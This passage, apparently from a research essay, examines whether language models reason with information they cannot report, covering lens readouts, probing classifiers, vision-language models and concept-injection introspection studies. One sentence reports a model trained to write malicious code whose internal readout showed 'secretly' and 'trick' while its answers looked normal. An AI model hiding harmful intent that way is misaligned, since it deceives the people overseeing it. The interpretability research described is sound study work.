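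Suppose a model represents Frenchness, Chineseness and being a capital city along three separate axes. France is then (1, 0, 0), China is (0, 1, 0), Paris is (1, 0, 1) and Beijing is (0, 1, 1). Given "the capital of the country that makes champagne", the model can add Frenchness, from "champagne", to the third entry, from "capital", and get Paris. Swapping France for China exchanges the first two entries and turns Paris into Beijing. The answer changes as it would in two-hop reasoning, although the model never used the country to look up its capital.

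Nanda doesn't think this explains the results from Claude, where swapping the bridge worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer. He also finds the choice between A and B hard to explain this way, since the word "repeat" doesn't resemble the letter A. He says experimenter error or the weaker model may have caused the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. He considers the main claims replicated and is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory.

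His replication doesn't show whether report and reasoning share a component in Qwen, because the tests he lists don't include splitting a representation into its J-space component and the remainder. A smaller reproduction in *J-Space* used Gemma 3 4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The layers in which researchers find a bridge therefore depend on the lens they use.

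### Can a search that starts from words find what has none?

Gurnee and colleagues used a lens that starts from words, so finding that a model reasons with what the lens picks out doesn't rule out that it also reasons with information it can't report. Similarly, a survey of French speakers can show that many of them play chess, but not that all chess players speak French.

The component split partly answers this objection, because the researchers found the vectors for the bridges without the lens. If the model had reasoned mainly with a part of the representation that it couldn't use for report, swapping the remainder should have had the larger effect. But the researchers still had to choose the bridges, and they chose things with names, such as countries and animals. They needed some idea of what a concept was before they could write 20 prompts that implied it. The split therefore shows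 how a model reasons with things it can name, but provides little evidence about whether it also reasons with things it can't.

Butlin and his co-authors imagine a "W-space" containing the representations that function as a model's workspace, and ask how closely the J-space matches it. The J-space may have separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" where the W-space has a single representation of a dog. The W-space might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, a distinction no single token makes. If the two spaces overlap only in part, experiments on the J-space could give similar results but would miss the rest of the W-space.

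### Outside the lens but still reportable

A concept can be missing from the J-space even though the model can report it. Any model that knows the word "photosynthesis" can write it, for example, although the word takes several tokens. The researchers built a second tool, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that led up to w without using it. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of these passages and calculated

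t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average activation for the word and μ is the average for all the words. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts in which the model is about to say w from those in which it isn't.

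On 126 reasoning prompts with bridges one to four tokens long, the J-lens found fewer of the longer bridges, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of bridges followed the same pattern. Many of the J-lens's failures therefore involve concepts that a model can both reason with and name. But the template lens also starts from words, so it can't find a concept for which the model has no word or phrase.

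Models also have different vocabularies, and Qwen's includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Nanda and his students found that phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens readout when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When they pushed the activations away from these directions, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Just removing the directions had little effect, and they describe the finding as preliminary. They suspect that models trained mainly on English have similar representations, which the lens can't detect because English has no single token for them.

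### The puzzle of small numbers

Number words are the most obvious place to look for reasoning outside the J-space, because swapping one for another never produced the expected answer. In some other categories, the swap may just have been too weak, since doubling its strength raised total successes from 76 to 101 out of 192.

In the arithmetic experiment, each intermediate result appeared in the readout, so numbers are probably not always outside the J-space. Nanda notes that a separate analysis, which found directions by averaging activations, located the results in the same layers. But the arithmetic experiment used Opus 4.5 and a different task, so the number words remain unexplained.

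Even if Sonnet 4.5 computes with small numbers outside the J-space, it may still be able to report them, since it can say "seven". To test this, researchers could find the direction for 7 by averaging activations across many sums that produce 7 as an intermediate result. They could then replace it with the direction for 8, and ask for the final answer in one run and the intermediate result in another. If both changed, the model would be able to report the number. If only the final answer changed, the model would be calculating with a number it couldn't report.

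The second result would still need checking because, as with the line width, the model might have used 8 in its calculation and then worked out the 7 separately when asked.

### Describing a method

Dehaene and Naccache cite research by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. The model misdescribed a process rather than a piece of information, so this is not a clear example of reasoning with information it cannot report.

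Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 in two parallel parts. One part estimates that the total is in the nineties, and the other works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. If someone asks the model how it got the answer, it might reply that it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, because that is how people usually explain addition. The reply is wrong about the method, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't report the estimate or the last digit, because nobody asked about either.

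The model's method may exist only in its weights, without the model representing it at all. There would then be no representation for researchers to swap or for an access boundary to exclude.

Sometimes a model represents what it is about to do. When it chose between A and B, for example, the J-space contained words for repeating or switching. Researchers could swap these words and then ask the model which strategy it had used. If its choice changed but its explanation didn't, the strategy would have guided the choice without being available for that report. Lindsey's result doesn't show this, because it compares an explanation with a mechanism, and the model may have had no single representation of that mechanism to report.

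### What would a convincing case look like?

Researchers would need to start with a concept that has no name, and show that a model reasons with it before they test whether the model can report it. For example, they could train a model on stories about invented animals of two kinds, without mentioning the kinds. Animals of one kind sleep by day, eat roots and avoid water, while the others sleep at night, eat fish and swim. The researchers could then tell the model that a new animal sleeps by day, and ask whether the animal will cross a river to reach a field of roots.

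The researchers could average the model's activations over many animals of each kind to find a direction that separates the kinds. If swapping the kinds changed the model's conclusions about food, water and a newly invented question together, the model would probably be using a shared representation of the kind. If it had only learned separate associations, such as one between sleeping by day and eating roots, changing one would be less likely to affect the others.

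To test report, researchers would teach the model a made-up name for each kind of animal, using other animals as examples, and ask which name fits the new animal. They would use both open questions and forced choices, and let the model answer in words or with an agreed signal. The model might fail only because it hadn't learned the names, so they would also tell it an animal's name and check that it drew the right conclusions. Training should include examples that go from animal to name and from name to animal, because a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A".

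| Effect of exchanging the kinds | Conclusions change | Reported name changes | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the exchange | Yes | Yes | The kind is available for reasoning and report |
| Only the conclusions follow | Yes | No | The model reasons with a representation that it doesn't use for report |
| Only the name follows | No | Yes | Report doesn't depend on what the model reasons with |
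| Neither follows | No | No | The direction is wrong, or the model doesn't use it |

Only the second row could be evidence that a model reasons with information it cannot report, and only if the names it reported were no more accurate than chance. If the model named the right kind despite the exchange, it would have access to the kind through some other representation.

Researchers would also have to distinguish a model that can't report something from one that has learned not to. In a model trained to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens readout, even when its answers looked unremarkable. These words were in a form that the model was disposed to verbalise. Information that a model keeps secret is still reportable. To show that the model wasn't just withholding information about the kinds of animals, researchers could reward accurate names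 in some trials and look for the made-up names in the readout. If the names never appeared there, the model still couldn't supply them when rewarded for doing so, and its conclusions still followed the kind of animal in unfamiliar problems, then the model would be reasoning with information it couldn't report.

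## What does it show if information appears only when the model is probed?

A model that fails to name something it is reasoning about may name it when researchers ask differently. "Probing" can refer to several methods of finding such information, and these methods support different conclusions about what the model can access.

Researchers can train a classifier to read the information from a model's activations without the model answering anything. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry the information. Researchers can also ask the model a pointed question or offer it a choice of answers. A correct reply shows that the model can reach the answer with that much help. Or they can strengthen a representation inside the model until it reports the information, which shows that a strong enough version of the representation can affect the model's output.

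### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether three small open models encode facts that they don't state. They used about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured the model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

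The value of K depends on the method used to score the answers. One score was the probability that the model would write the answer. Another was the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third came from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations after it had processed the question and answer together.

The table gives the scores when Gemma 2 9B was asked who makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

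| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

On average, K was 40% higher with the classifier than with the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

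A classifier can sometimes work out the answer itself, which is why researchers use control tasks. That is unlikely here, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on other questions, and it couldn't have learned from those who makes the bus. In most of the training pairs, the model's first-choice answer was right and a more randomly sampled answer was wrong, so the classifier could have learned merely to favour likely answers. But it would then have done badly on answers the model never gave.

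But the researchers added the right answer to the list whenever the model had failed to produce it. The classifier therefore shows that the model's activations distinguish a right answer from wrong ones once the model has read that answer. Similarly, people can recognise a name they couldn't recall.

The fairest comparison is between the classifier and the "True" question, because both are given the answer. This question was the best of the output-based scores in every test, so the 40% gap is measured against it. Llama's gap was so small because the question helped it so much. Much of what Llama leaves unstated therefore seems to show up in its output when it is asked the right question. More remained hidden in Gemma, although the classifier had the advantage of training and a better question might have closed more of the gap.

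The classifier doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers could shift the activations along the classifier's direction and see whether the model's judgement of an answer changes.

### Visual information that doesn't reach the answer

A vision-language model usually has an encoder that turns an image into vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into input for the language model, and the language model itself. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what they could read from the encoder with the whole model's answers.

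In one task, researchers marked a point in a photograph and four points in another photograph of the same scene, and asked which of the four matched the first. To get an answer from the encoder, they chose the point whose vector was most similar to the first point's vector. They also gave the whole model a blank image to see how it would answer without visual information. The table shows results for one encoder, DINOv2.

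| Task | Guessing | Read from the encoder | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in the same scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Choose the nearer object | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

Even when forced to choose between given answers, the model did little better than it would have without the image. Blindsight patients do better than this when they guess. By the criterion of report, the model did not have access to the visual information.

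The information did reach the language model. Fu and colleagues could still extract it with similar readouts from most of the model's layers, though for some tasks accuracy fell sharply in the last one. In case the wording of the question was the problem, they added as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt, but this helped only slightly. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than training the encoder or the projector. In the matching tasks, this training also made the model's attention focus more on the marked points.

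In these tasks, the encoder describes each part of the image, but the researchers' readout compares the descriptions and picks the best match. The original model may never have made that comparison. If so, it had no hidden answer to report, but it did have information it could have used to work one out. Training then gave it a new way to use that information, so its success afterwards doesn't show that it had access before.

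Later results are more mixed. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for dividing an image into objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model, then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the visual representations in three models and found that the language model could largely compensate, which suggests that the language model is not always the weak point.

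In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the accuracy of several families of models without further training, by highlighting the parts of an image that the models' deeper layers already attended to. This is closer to showing that the information was accessible, because the models could use it once the relevant part of the image stood out. But the researchers supplied the highlighting, and a model that can't do this itself still needs outside help.

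### Does a question reveal access or create it?

In the paired-question experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "adjective" entered the J-space only when the question before the passage asked for the part of speech. Similarly, "past" never appeared in the readout when the model just had to continue a passage about past events, but it did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place.

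The model still continued the passage in the right tense. Since the passages were identical, the question must have caused the difference in the readout.

Workspace theorists would probably call the tense preconscious before the question, since it was strong enough to guide the model's writing and attention could make it generally available. In the brain, though, preconscious information is already held in a sensory buffer when attention reaches it. When asked, the model might have translated the representation that guided its choice of verb into the word "past", or it might have worked out the tense afresh from the passage, as it might with the width of a line.

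On either explanation, the label was accessible to the model, since an ordinary question was enough to produce it, but the model accessed it only when asked, since the label wasn't in general use before. It remains uncertain whether the representation that guides the model's grammar is itself accessible.

Researchers could test this by putting the question after the passage, so that it can't affect how the model reads the passage, and replacing the representation of past tense with one of present tense. If this changed both the model's answer and its continuation, the answer would depend on information that was already guiding the writing.

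A question can also supply part of the answer. "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" narrows the possibilities to about ten, and "Is it an adjective or an adverb?" narrows them to two. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about passages where the next word is a different part of speech. A model that uses the passage, rather than relying on the question, will change its answer.

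### Injecting a concept until the model reports it

Interventions can avoid the risk of naming the answer in the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector v for the concept, which he added to the residual stream:

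h_new = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the concept injection at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words, and it had to name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the true false alarm rate is about 4%.

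Success depended heavily on the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually denied detecting anything. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply, and at still higher strengths the text became garbled. In one case, the injected concept was "ocean". The model denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept influenced what the model wrote even though the model didn't report it.

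Making a concept stronger can't show that the weaker version was accessible. A person who sees a bright light might not have seen a dim one in the same place. To draw conclusions about ordinary processing, researchers would have to compare the strength of the injected concept with how strongly the model represents that concept when it reads about it.

But strength doesn't explain every failure to report. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept into its J-space component and a remainder, and injected each separately. The J-space component produced reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength. This is better evidence of a boundary than a failure to report a weak signal would be, because the format of the representation mattered as well as its strength.

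### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts and counting only coherent replies. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected an injection on 54% of trials but named the right concept on only 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

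When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access, its wrong answers should have been related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

They think the model names the concept correctly because the injection pushes it towards the word while it writes. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, the model named the right concept much less often. So in their main experiment, the intervention may have supplied the answer, as a leading question can.

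*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports an even larger gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that also takes images. The model reported 61% of injected concepts, 9% of random vectors and nothing when there was no injection. But it named the concept on only 3.3% of trials, less often than when the researchers injected the concept without asking about thoughts.

Even when a model says "yes", it may not be representing anything about its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether it is merely responding to an irregularity. Injection can also make a model agree to false statements. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed that it felt as though it had hands on 29% of trials. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. Lindsey found no such bias when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions.

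Access here depends on what the model can report. A model that only says "yes" has reported that something is unusual, but it still cannot report "bread". The experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 named "lightning" is better evidence of access to a concept, because the researchers injected the vector only while the model read the question. However, they had already written the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether the model could name the concept but not whether it would have noticed it.

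### A missing signal or a high threshold?

A model may deny an injection because it has no usable signal, or because training has taught it to say no. In trials where their models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers than without an injection, then fell in the late layers. Injection didn't have this effect on ordinary questions whose answer was no.

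*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that could explain why information appears only when the model is probed. Some features promote "No" by default, and features in earlier layers suppress them in response to an injection. Training may also teach models to deny having thoughts, so the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests. Detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

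The edit may have lowered the model's threshold for reporting a detection without improving its ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. In signal detection theory, the later rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.8. The earlier rates correspond to the same sensitivity if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which would usually produce no false alarms in a hundred trials.

A change of prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model detected 0.3% of them by default and 39.9% after reading a document which argued that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document also improved the match between the nine injected concepts and the ones the model named, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information.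 Perfect naming would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. A greater willingness to say "yes" wouldn't by itself explain that improvement. However, Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could have made the right word more likely without the model recognising anything.

A forced choice would largely avoid the problem of caution. Researchers could give a model two passages, inject a concept into one and ask which it was. They would vary the order and include trials without an injection to check whether the model prefers one position. If the model chose correctly but denied an injection when asked about a single passage, a high threshold for reporting one would be a likely explanation. If it did no better than chance while a classifier could still find the injection, the information would probably be unavailable for that report.

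### Information with no easy wording

A model may have access to something it can't easily put into words. For example, nobody knows what, if anything, a random vector means to a model, so there is no correct name to give. Lindsey had to make random vectors much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

Real concepts also differ in how easy they are to express. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, in Gemma, the main direction separating concepts the model often detected from those it rarely detected had a correlation of 0.6 with how easily the model could put them into words. Researchers should therefore not treat a failure to name a concept as a failure of access until they have tried other ways for the model to report it.

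Researchers could test for a category without using its usual name by asking for a description, teaching the model a new name, or having it choose an example of the same kind. To test for "adjective", for example, they could ask whether "blue" or "quickly" is more like the word that should come next. But if the model chooses "blue" only because it fits the sentence, it may be using its routine for predicting text. A better test would use an unfamiliar rule, such as pressing one key before words like "blue" and another before words like "quickly".

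### When is it only an unasked question?

If a plain question draws out the information, and the model can then use the answer in other tasks, the information was already accessible and nobody had asked for it. This is probably true of the grammatical labels, although the researchers didn't test many further uses. The information was also accessible if the model fails an open question only because it is cautious or lacks a word, and succeeds once researchers remove that obstacle.

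The case for a boundary is stronger if the model represents the information clearly but can't report it or use it for reasoning and control until someone supplies the answer or edits its activations. Researchers need to test reasoning before they test report, as with a blindsight patient's guess.

Researchers could ask Gemma whether the company that makes the Volvo B58 bus has its headquarters in Sweden or Germany. If Gemma reliably answered "Germany", which fits BMW, and also gave answers that fit BMW on other questions that depend on the manufacturer, the right manufacturer would be unavailable for reasoning as well as for report. If it answered "Sweden", it might be using the right manufacturer without being able to name it, though it might also just associate the word "Volvo" in the question with Sweden.

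A model that writes out its reasoning could also list possible manufacturers and check each one, prompting itself much as Block's super-blindsight patient does. It would then have access to the answer without outside help. But this works only if the right answer is on the list, and in the cases Gekhman and colleagues describe, the model didn't produce that answer in 1,000 attempts.
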